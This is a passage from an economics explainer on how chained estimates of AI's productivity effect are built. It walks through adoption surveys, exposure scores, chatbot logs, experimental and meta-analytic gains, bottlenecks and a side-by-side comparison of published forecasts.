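| RPS | November 2025 | Uses generative AI for the job | 41% | 12% |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | About 50% | 12% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, household survey | March 2026 | Has used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | 13% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Uses AI for work at least monthly | 45% | – |

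The 13% comes from multiplying the 55% of workers who have used AI by the 24% of those users who did so every day in the previous week. Surveys that measure daily use find very similar rates, so most of the difference in adoption rates comes from occasional users. These users matter much less to a chained estimate because AI plays little part in their work.

A headline rate can also stay nearly flat while use becomes more frequent. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup figures for the third quarter of 2026, when 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, only slightly more than in late 2025. Daily use had risen from 12% to 16%.

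### The rate a chain needs

A chained estimate of AI's effect on productivity normally needs the share of exposed work that people do with AI, weighted by the value of that work. If a lawyer earning $100 an hour does an hour of exposed work with AI, and a clerk earning $25 an hour does an hour of exposed work without it, AI is used for half of the hours but 80% of the work's value, as measured by pay. None of the headline adoption rates measures this share. They count firms or people, include those who hardly use AI, and don't separate exposed work from other work.

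The task data from Bick and colleagues come closer. In four waves of the RPS between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important activities for that worker's occupation. Workers selected the ones they performed, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. Bick and colleagues put these results into a formula like Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = (ω₁ × a₁ × g₁) + (ω₂ × a₂ × g₂) + …

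For each task, ω is its share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g is the gain when they do. This formula multiplies adoption by the gain separately for each task, which avoids the problem with multiplying averages.

Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, but no task exceeds 70%. In their published distribution, about 26% of tasks have adoption rates below 10%, 31% are between 10% and 20%, 22% are between 20% and 30%, and the rest are higher. Taking the midpoint of each band gives a rough average of about 20%, roughly half the share of workers who use AI at all.

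The share of work done with AI is probably below even 20%, because a worker who uses it for one report in five counts as a user for the whole task. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, although a few minutes with a chatbot can contribute to a much longer piece of work. But adoption is highest in well-paid professional occupations, so weighting by pay would raise the average. The RPS may also miss AI built into other software, because workers don't always notice it.

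### How well exposure predicts use

The 20% average covers all tasks, but a chained estimate requires the rate for exposed tasks. The two rates would be similar if people used AI equally often for exposed and unexposed tasks. Bick and colleagues' comparison of AI use with exposure scores is important for checking whether they do.

| Exposure score | Variation in use explained, by occupation | Variation in use explained, by task |
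|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (AIOE) | 53% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, beta | 40% | 34% |
| Webb (AI patents) | 23% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, alpha | 5% | 7% |
| Suitability for machine learning | 1% | – |

Alpha, the exposure measure that leaves out tasks needing extra software, is a poor predictor of where people use AI, and zeta, which counts those tasks in full, is a far better one. An analyst who chooses alpha to be cautious may therefore select the wrong tasks as well as fewer of them.

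Bick and colleagues also used zeta to predict each task's adoption rate and listed the twenty tasks where the prediction was furthest off. The predictions for these tasks range from 9% to 27.8%. Eight of them share the maximum, which probably corresponds to full exposure. If so, about 28% of workers use AI for a typical fully exposed task and about 9% for a typical unexposed one. The 28% is the closest available figure to the rate needed for a chained estimate, though it still isn't weighted by time or pay. It also can be combined only with an exposure share based on zeta, because a stricter definition of exposure would select different tasks.

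The largest prediction errors by occupation were in office support. Zeta predicts that 54% of receptionists use AI, but only 8% do. For customer service representatives, it predicts 61%, and the actual figure is 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and limited technical skills may limit these workers' use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured one of the gains in Acemoglu's chain in customer support. A chain that combines that gain with an average or predicted adoption rate could therefore overstate the effect in the occupation where the gain was measured.

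Workers' occupations and tasks leave most of the variation in their AI use unexplained. Occupation accounts for about 18% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI. The particular task accounts for 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Some people use AI for much more of their work than colleagues doing the same job.

Countries with higher exposure also tend to have higher adoption. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated exposure for 141 countries on a scale where Luxembourg scores 0.37 and Burundi 0.14. A score 0.10 higher was associated with a generative AI adoption rate 19 percentage points higher. Exposure may not cause the higher adoption, because richer countries have both more office work and better access to technology. But an analyst who combines a poor country's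 exposure with an American adoption rate will probably overestimate AI's effect in the poor country.

### Chatbot logs and double counting

Company logs are an alternative to asking workers what they do. To compare the two, Bick and colleagues calculated each task's share of all AI use in the RPS and in logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The survey's correlation with the logs was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. Correlations between the companies' logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

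A few generic tasks cause much of the disagreement. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O\*NET task list includes it. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, the sorting software classifies the chat as editing, while the lawyer would probably report drafting legal documents. The ten largest tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, but 22% in the survey.

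Logs also count chats instead of workers. Suppose 100 people do task A and 20 of them use AI, with ten chats each. Another 50 people do task B and 30 of them use AI, with two chats each. Task A produces 200 of the 260 chats, or 77%, even though the adoption rate is 20% for task A and 60% for task B.

Chat shares add up to 100% however many people use AI, so they contain no information about the overall level of adoption. Bick and colleagues show that if every task took the same number of chats, the total gain would be:

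productivity gain = a × (c₁ × g₁ + c₂ × g₂ + …)

Here, c is each task's share of chats, and a is the share of all work for which people use AI. The formula correctly includes the adoption rate once.

Multiplying by an adoption rate is a mistake when the exposure score already measures how much of the work people do with AI. If 50% of work is exposed and people use AI for 30% of that exposed work, a score based on use should be 15%. Multiplying that by the 30% adoption rate again gives 4.5%, which is too low by a factor of 3.3. The error grows as the adoption rate falls, so it is largest for new technologies.

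A forecast can start from a score based on use, but the analyst should multiply it by the factor by which adoption is expected to grow. If adoption in exposed work doubles from 30% to 60%, a score of 15% becomes 30%. Multiplying the score by the new 60% adoption rate would give 9%, wrongly implying that AI use fell.

### Estimating future adoption

Chains used to estimate AI's impact ten years ahead require a predicted adoption rate instead of today's. Acemoglu used Svanberg and colleagues' estimate that 23% of the pay for computer vision tasks goes to tasks worth automating. Whether that figure applies to other kinds of AI depends largely on how firms pay for the technology.

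A vision system is expensive to build and maintain, but a chatbot subscription has no comparable upfront cost. At a hypothetical price of $30 a month, a subscription would pay for itself if it saved a worker on $48,000 a year about 18 minutes a week. The 23% could therefore be far too low for tasks where workers only need a chatbot. It may be more realistic for systems that a firm must connect to its own data and procedures, where the costs look more like those of computer vision.

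Current use suggests that Acemoglu's assumption is low. His figures imply that AI will take over or assist with 4.6% of all work within ten years (20% × 23%). In the RPS, workers already regularly use AI in about 20% of the cases where someone performs a task. If AI plays a part in 23% of the work in those cases, it already plays a part in 4.6% of all work. Nobody has measured that share, but 23% doesn't seem especially high.

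Firms' plans are a reasonable guide to AI adoption over short periods. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The Census figures for May to July 2026 averaged about 21%.

For longer periods, forecasters often borrow the path of an earlier technology such as electricity or the computer. Adoption of these technologies tended to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then levelling off. A common version is the logistic curve:

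adoption rate = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, t is time, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The early part of the curve provides very little information about the ceiling. The table shows three logistic curves that all pass through the Census rates for mid-November 2025 (17.3%) and early October 2026 (24.6%).

| Assumed ceiling | Curve's rate in April 2026 | Curve's rate in October 2036 |
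|---|---|---|
| 30% of firms | 21.2% | 30% |
| 50% of firms | 20.7% | 50% |
| 100% of firms | 20.6% | 98% |

In April 2026 the three curves are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. That gap is smaller than the noise in the survey, whose estimate of the adoption rate once fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between consecutive rounds. But by 2036 the highest curve is more than three times the lowest, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which the analyst has to assume.

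A borrowed adoption curve also has to use the same unit as the rest of the chain. The RPS question about AI follows the wording of one that the US government asked about computers at work between 1984 and 2003, so the two technologies can be compared by share of workers. But a worker counts as a user from the first task, and may go on to use the technology for more tasks. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Some of that difference may be because enthusiasts start earlier. If experience leads people to use AI for more of their work, the share of work done with AI will keep rising after the share of workers who use it has levelled off.

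## What measured productivity gains say about other work

Besides exposure and adoption, a chained estimate needs the productivity gain from using AI, which economists usually take from experiments. Each experiment covers one kind of work, one group of workers and one generation of AI models, but economists then apply the result to work that nobody has tested.

### Two early experiments

Acemoglu's chain averages the results of two experiments, both with models that are now several generations old.

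Noy and Zhang ran their writing experiment online in January and February 2023, with GPT-3.5. The participants, who included marketers, consultants, data analysts and managers, each did two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, Noy and Zhang asked half of them to sign up for ChatGPT and let them use it for the second. Professionals in the same occupations graded the texts without knowing which group had written them, and writers earned a bonus for good grades. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less.

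That difference is the effect of having access to ChatGPT, but a chain needs the effect of using it because it already includes an adoption rate. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used the tool, but so did 10% to 20% of the control group, so the experiment raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. Dividing 11 minutes by that increase suggests that people who used ChatGPT because of the experiment saved 16 to 18 minutes, cutting their time by at least 58%. That reduction would meet the threshold in Eloundou and colleagues' exposure rubric, while the headline 40% would not.

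ChatGPT did most of the writing in Noy and Zhang's experiment. A third of the participants given ChatGPT submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited spent only about three minutes doing so, with no effect on their grades. This worked because the tasks called for clear, generic prose and didn't require precise facts or inside knowledge. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in the wider economy. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers.

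The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested an even older model, GPT-3. The employer introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. It suggested replies and technical documents, which agents could ignore. The published version of the study covers 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant at different times. It compares how results changed for agents who got the assistant with how they changed for agents who didn't have it. Before the assistant arrived, agents resolved about two issues an hour. The assistant raised that rate by 0.3, or 15%.

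The average chat became only 8.5% shorter, but output rose by more than that because agents also handled more chats at once. A chained estimate based on the time saved per chat would therefore understate the gain.

Gains also varied widely around the 15% average. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, so a chained estimate for the US economy that uses the 15% figure relies largely on data from workers elsewhere.

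A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), shows that results can differ even within the same kind of job. Using AI cut response times by about 12% in one group of customer-service agents but raised them by 9% in another. Customers of the group that slowed down were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to seek help again within ten minutes.

### Results for other kinds of work

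The economist Alex Imas reviews research up to March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The experiments in the review measured effects ranging from large productivity gains to losses.

| Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Writing one small web server program | 56% faster |
| Software development at three large companies | 26% more code changes completed |
| Consulting tasks within GPT-4's abilities | 25% faster, with better results |
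| A consulting task beyond GPT-4's abilities | Performance 19 percentage points worse |
| Running a small business in Kenya | No significant average effect on revenue or profit |
| Screening mammograms in Sweden | 44% fewer readings by radiologists, 29% more cancers detected |

The Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women shows that gains in real workplaces can be large. But it tested a specialised system in a process where two radiologists normally read every scan, so AI could remove much of the second reading. Few jobs have a step that is so easy to drop. In Kenya, the average effect was roughly zero, but businesses that were already doing well gained about 15%, while those doing badly lost 8% to 10%.

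Productivity gains also depend on who uses AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Both more and less educated participants did better with AI, and the gap between them shrank by three-quarters. But Imas notes that AI use outside experiments is concentrated among better-paid office workers. Multiplying a gain measured largely on novices by an adoption rate that reflects mostly experienced professionals will probably produce too high an estimate.

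### Averages across studies

Pooling many experiments makes a chain less dependent on any one of them. Coupé and Wu found 45 studies of generative AI at work and could express the results of 41 as percentage changes in productivity. The 1,161 estimates have a median of 14.7% and a mean of 26.2%, and about one in six is zero or negative. Almost none of the variation is sampling error, so the studies seem to be measuring different effects.

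The preferred average of about 17% depends on how Coupé and Wu correct for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish results more often when they show a clear effect. A small study has a large margin of error, so its result is usually statistically significant only if the estimated gain is large. If small studies that find little stay unpublished, the published average will be too high. The less precise studies here report larger gains, which is a warning sign of this bias.

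To correct for this, researchers fit a line or curve to the estimates and extend it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. Two common versions are:

estimate = a + b × (standard error)

estimate = a + b × (standard error)²

In each, a is the corrected average. The version with the plain standard error gives 7.4%, and the squared version gives 16.7%. Researchers conventionally use the plain version to test whether there is any effect and, if there is, take its size from the squared version, as Coupé and Wu do. But the plain version fits their data better on the measure they use to choose between models, so an average of around 7% is hard to dismiss. If treated as a rise in output per hour, 7.4% would reduce the result of Acemoglu's chain to 0.17%, compared with about 0.36% for the preferred average.

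The 17% also combines measures of quantity, such as speed, with measures of quality. Coupé and Wu estimate gains of 22.5% for quantity and 8.0% for quality, although the difference is not statistically significant. A chain built on time savings should use the quantity figure, which would raise the result to about 0.45%.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 results from 14 studies, all on programming. It found an average Hedges' g of 0.33, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. This is not a percentage, so it can't go straight into a chain of estimates. The 11 minutes saved in Noy and Zhang's experiment were 0.75 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.33 there would have been about 5 minutes, or 18% of the time.

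### The error of the average and the spread of effects

Maier and colleagues' average has a standard error of 0.13, which measures the uncertainty in the average itself. The effects vary much more between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.47 (the square root of the between-study variance, 0.22). Further studies would reduce the standard error but not this variation. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would slow programmers down in about a quarter of settings, even though the average is clearly positive.

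Which figure a forecast needs depends on how much work it covers. For the average gain across n kinds of work, equally important and independent of one another, the error is:

√(SE² + τ² ÷ n)

SE is the standard error of the average and τ is the spread. With Maier and colleagues' figures, the error is 0.49 for a single setting, 0.20 for ten and 0.14 for a hundred. A forecast for one firm or occupation therefore needs to include the full spread. In a national forecast, gains above and below the average largely cancel, so the error is only slightly larger than SE.

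This cancelling helps only if the studies are typical of the work in the forecast. Half of the programming studies took place in laboratories, where the average effect was 0.73. The average was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither was statistically different from zero. Those two averages are imprecise because they come from only three company studies and four open-source ones. Still, any weighted average of the two would be at most 0.19, well below the overall average of 0.33, which partly reflects how many researchers chose to run their studies in laboratories. The standard error doesn't account for such choices, so a national forecast needs an extra allowance for them.

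### Experienced developers and AI agents

The nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) measured a productivity loss in its first trial with experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked through 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

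METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

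A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure 5%. Agents also make the measurements less reliable, because developers who switch to other work while an agent is running find it hard to record how long each task took.

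Experiments with agents outside programming raise other measurement problems. Imas describes one by Ju and Aral in which people created advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams produced about 73% more ad text per worker, but human pairs made better images. A human-AI team has one worker instead of two, so 73% more text per worker would mean about 13% less text per team. An analyst would be misreading the 73% if they used it as the gain from giving every existing worker an agent.

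### From a task to a job

Even a correct figure for one task doesn't apply to the whole job. If a worker spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week drafting reports, and AI cuts the drafting time by 40%, the worker saves 4 hours, or 10% of the week.

| Step | Hours gained | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts drafting from 10 hours to 6 | 4 | 10% |
| Extra checking and corrections take 1 hour | 3 | 7.5% |
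| The worker takes 1 of those hours as breaks | 2 | 5% |
| The other 2 go to work worth half as much per hour | Equivalent to 1 | 2.5% |

The first step is simple arithmetic, but the others depend on how people and employers respond.

The experiments include only some of the checking that AI output needs. Noy and Zhang's timings include the time participants spent editing, but participants did not have to verify facts. In the trials at three large companies, developers using AI completed 26% more code changes, but the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

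People who don't use AI also do some of the checking. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Reviewing AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work these workers reported. Many teachers, for example, now check whether pupils wrote their homework with AI. About 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot at work also reported extra work because of AI. A trial that compares users with non-users would miss this extra work, or even overstate AI's benefit if the work slowed down the control group.

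Work that AI doesn't speed up can also delay the rest. A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. Merola, Ernst and colleagues, whose International Labour Organization (ILO) brief is discussed below, cite research in which AI-assisted programmers contributed more code, but their teams spent more time discussing it.

Time savings also exaggerate the gain when AI changes what people choose to do. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the project may hardly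 have needed it, so counting all those hours as saved overstates the benefit.

What workers do with the time they save is harder to establish. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put it into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. By contrast, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) report in the ILO brief *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* that workers in Korea used much of the saved time for leisure during working hours. Those who saved more time were not much more likely to report higher output.

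### Savings of a few per cent of hours

Surveys of users avoid some of these steps by asking about the whole job. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Experiments in some of the same occupations had found gains of more than 15%.

Much of this gap comes from comparing gains on a task with gains across a whole job. If AI saves 15% of the time on the tasks people use it for, and those tasks make up 19% of their work, it saves 2.8% of all hours. The typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and saved 6% to 7% of working time on those days. Multiplying these averages gives 1.5% to 2.3%, less than the reported 2.8%. People who save more time probably also use AI more often, which is the covariance problem described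 earlier.

Humlum and Vestergaard also think experiments have focused on the most suitable occupations and provided better conditions than most workplaces. Time savings were largest in occupations that experiments had covered, such as marketing and software development, and about half as large for teachers, accountants and financial advisers. Savings also depended on whether the employer encouraged AI use. Marketing professionals saved 6.8% of their hours where it did, while teachers saved only 0.6% where it didn't.

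Merola and colleagues compare the Danish result with surveys from two other countries.

| Country | Hours saved by users | Hours saved across all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark (11 exposed occupations) | About 3% | – |
| South Korea | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.4% |

These figures already reflect how much of each job AI helps with, so a chain should not multiply them by exposure again.

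The adoption rate also has to be chosen carefully. The two US figures imply that the 5.4% applies to workers who account for about 26% of all hours (1.4 ÷ 5.4). Multiplying 5.4% by the 41% of workers who used generative AI in late 2025 would give 2.2% instead of 1.4%, because the 41% includes occasional users and comes from a later date.

Reported savings may also be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. If Danish workers overestimate their savings too, the gap between surveys and experiments is wider than it appears.

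Researchers can check earnings and hours against official records, but not output. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish registers and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on users' earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. This is strong evidence against a rapid change in pay, but it doesn't rule out a productivity gain of a few per cent. Employers may keep the benefit of higher output, and employees may work the same hours however much they produce.

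### When the links describe different models

The measured productivity gain is often the oldest figure in a chained estimate, because experiments take time to run and publish. Anyone who combines the customer-support result with a current adoption rate is assuming that people gain no more from today's models than the support agents gained from GPT-3.

Newer models can do more, which is a good reason to think the estimate from such a chain is too low. METR's returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time within about a year, even though the second trial probably missed the tasks best suited to AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. The trend in these answers may be more informative than the levels, since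 METR's trial measured a slowdown in spring 2025, although with different people.

Maier and colleagues, however, found no increase in the average effect on programming as they added studies from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that model capability may not be the main influence on productivity. But a running average that still includes the oldest studies changes slowly, and their search ended in December 2025, so their result is weak evidence about the agents that developers use now.

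The average time saving can also stay flat or fall while AI improves, if people start to use it for harder work. Suppose that AI can help with 20% of work and saves 30% of the time spent on it, which is 6% of all work time. A better model saves 35% on that work and can also help with another, harder 20%, where it saves 15%. The total saving rises to 10% of all work time, but the average saving on work where AI helps falls from 30% to 25%.

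| Links used | Exposure | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the old model | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Only exposure updated | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Only gain updated | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Both from the new model | 40% | 25% | 10% |

Updating only one link can therefore make the estimate worse. Updating only the gain makes AI appear to have become less useful, and updating only exposure makes the estimate too high.

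The choice of tasks usually pushes estimates up. Researchers need tasks that are brief to describe, quick to finish and easy to grade consistently, and early chatbots were especially good at such tasks. The small savings that Danish workers reported in late 2024 suggest that task choice was the larger source of error in chained estimates for the first two years after ChatGPT's release. For programming in 2026, the age of the experiments may matter more. The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

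Better experiments on current models may be difficult to run. METR expects developers to become even less willing to work without AI as the tools improve, which would make it harder to recruit a fair comparison group. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from leaving out the work that AI speeds up most, but researchers would again have to decide which tasks represent the job.

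## From task savings to national productivity growth

After estimating exposure, adoption and the gain on each task, an analyst has to convert the task savings into national productivity growth. Most published estimates do this with Hulten's theorem, which weights each gain by the activity's share of the economy. The theorem is a first-order result, so it is exact only for very small gains. Large gains change the shares, and some effects of AI, such as new products, have no existing share to use as a weight.

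### Large gains and bottlenecks

Suppose a home inspector spends four hours travelling to and examining each house, then one hour writing a report. That makes eight inspections in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the writing to six minutes, each inspection takes 4.1 hours and the inspector can do 9.8 a week, a rise of 22%. Even if the report took no time, output would rise by only 25%, because each visit would still take four hours.

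The first improvement also makes the next one less valuable. Writing used to take up 20% of the inspector's time but now takes up 2.4%. Doubling its speed again would raise output by about 1%, while an analyst who still used the old 20% weight would expect at least 10%.

The value of a large gain depends on how readily people do more of whatever has become cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is zero for the inspector, because every inspection needs exactly one visit and one report. When σ is 1, people do so much more of the cheaper task that its share of total cost stays constant. When σ is above 1, its share grows. If a task with cost share s becomes A times as fast, productivity rises by:

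[s × A^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1)) − 1

When σ is 1, this becomes A^s − 1. The table applies the formula to a task that starts out as 20% of costs.

| σ | Productivity gain if the task becomes 1.1 times as fast | Productivity gain if it becomes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 34% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 105% |

The small speed-up gives about 2% in every row, so we can use the theorem without knowing how tasks fit together. For the tenfold speed-up, the highest result is almost five times the lowest.

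Economists also use two versions of the theorem, which give different results for large gains. Adhikari (2026) points out in *The AI Productivity Gap* that Acemoglu weights the percentage of time saved, while the AI company Anthropic weights the natural logarithm of the speed-up. A 27% time saving counts as 0.27 in Acemoglu's version and 0.31 in Anthropic's, while a tenfold speed-up counts as 0.90 and 2.30, respectively.

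The logarithm is correct when σ is 1, and the percentage saving is correct when σ is zero, as in the inspector's case, where each inspection takes 20% × 90% = 18% less time. Acemoglu's chain therefore already allows for this kind of bottleneck, and a further deduction would count it twice. The chain doesn't allow for bottlenecks that stop workers from using the time they save. If the local mortgage lender can process only eight inspections a week, faster reports won't raise output.

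### Spending, investment, new work and research

Spending can shift between industries much as time shifts between the inspector's tasks. If accountancy becomes much cheaper but clients buy little more of it, its share of spending shrinks, and further gains there add less to national productivity. Economists call this Baumol's disease, and allowing for it lowers the estimate. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 working paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes it in a model of many linked industries. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues report in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2025) that the extra terms were small compared with the first-order effect in most cases.

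Shifts between industries can also raise the estimate. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025), Arnon finds that the industries most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth than the rest of the economy. As AI increases their share of the economy, this shift adds a little under 0.04 percentage points a year to growth, even after adoption has levelled off.

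Hulten's theorem measures only the gain in TFP, which excludes output added by investment. But higher TFP encourages investment, and in the simplest growth model labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.6% becomes a labour productivity gain of 1%. The ratio is similar in the OECD paper, where AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth.

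New kinds of work usually push the true figure above the estimate, because the theorem can weight only activities that already exist. New ways of organising work have the same effect. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, describe how machines in early factories were lined up along a single shaft that drove them all. Electricity raised productivity substantially only in the 1910s, when each machine got its own small motor and managers could rearrange the floor into assembly lines. An economist who had measured what electricity saved on each existing factory task would have missed most of this gain. But Acemoglu warns that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value, in which case output could rise while people become worse off.

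Faster research could have the largest effect, because a steady flow of extra ideas can permanently raise the growth rate. When AI speeds up the production of goods and services, productivity rises to a higher level and growth then returns to normal. Even an extra 0.5% a year would overtake a one-off gain of 7% within 14 years. But research has bottlenecks too. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but researchers still have to test them in experiments.

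### The main estimates side by side

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts in which AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. The highest come from models in which AI automates most or all work. The table shows better-known estimates that start from tasks or jobs. The last two columns of figures are in percentage points a year, and a dash means there is no comparable number. The figures for Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the OECD's 2025 update come from Cunningham.

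| Estimate | Exposed work | Share of it done with AI | Labour saving | Labour's share of cost | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | – | 10 years |
| *Miracle or Myth?* (OECD) | About 30% | About 20% | About 30% of all costs | – | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | 10 years |
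| OECD update, US and UK | – | – | – | – | – | 0.4–1.3 | 10 years |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 40% | 23% in the long run | 25%, rising to 40% | – | 0.15 | – | To 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 25% | Widespread | – | – | – | 1.5 | 10 years after widespread adoption |
| McKinsey | – | – | – | – | – | 0.1–0.6 | To 2040 |
| Anthropic | Tasks in Claude conversations | 100% | About 80% | 64% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10 years |

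The estimates don't all cover the same decade. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period begins only once adoption is widespread, and its report notes that earlier productivity booms started about 20 years after the technological breakthrough. Arnon's figure is an annual average of an effect that peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as fewer tasks remain to automate.

Secondary sources also cite very different figures from McKinsey. Cunningham reports 0.1 to 0.6 points, while Bontadini and colleagues cite 3.5 points from the same 2023 report. The lower range is for generative AI alone, and the higher figure appears to include all other automation technologies too. Using 3.5 points as the estimate for generative AI would overstate even the top of McKinsey's range almost sixfold.

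The OECD inputs in the table are a rough summary by Bontadini and colleagues. Multiplied together, they give 0.18 points a year, which is below the OECD's published range. The gap probably comes from faster adoption in some scenarios and from supply chains, since cheaper output in one industry cuts costs in others. The 2025 update extends the method to all G7 economies. Gains in several of them are up to 50% smaller than in the US and UK because they have fewer exposed industries and slower assumed adoption.

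### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times Acemoglu's figure

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but get 0.68 percentage points a year instead of 0.07. Both estimates are products of the same four links, so we can calculate how much each link contributes to the gap.

Swapping one input at a time doesn't give a clear answer, because the result depends on the order. Changing only exposure in Acemoglu's chain from 20% to 60% adds 0.13 points. Making the same change last, after swapping the other three inputs, adds 0.46. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn the product into a sum:

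ln(total ratio) = ln(ratio of exposure) + ln(ratio of adoption) + ln(ratio of saving) + ln(ratio of labour share)

The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that sets the two papers side by side.

| Link | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed work | 20% | 60% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 47% |
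| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.17 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.48 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.06 | 3% |
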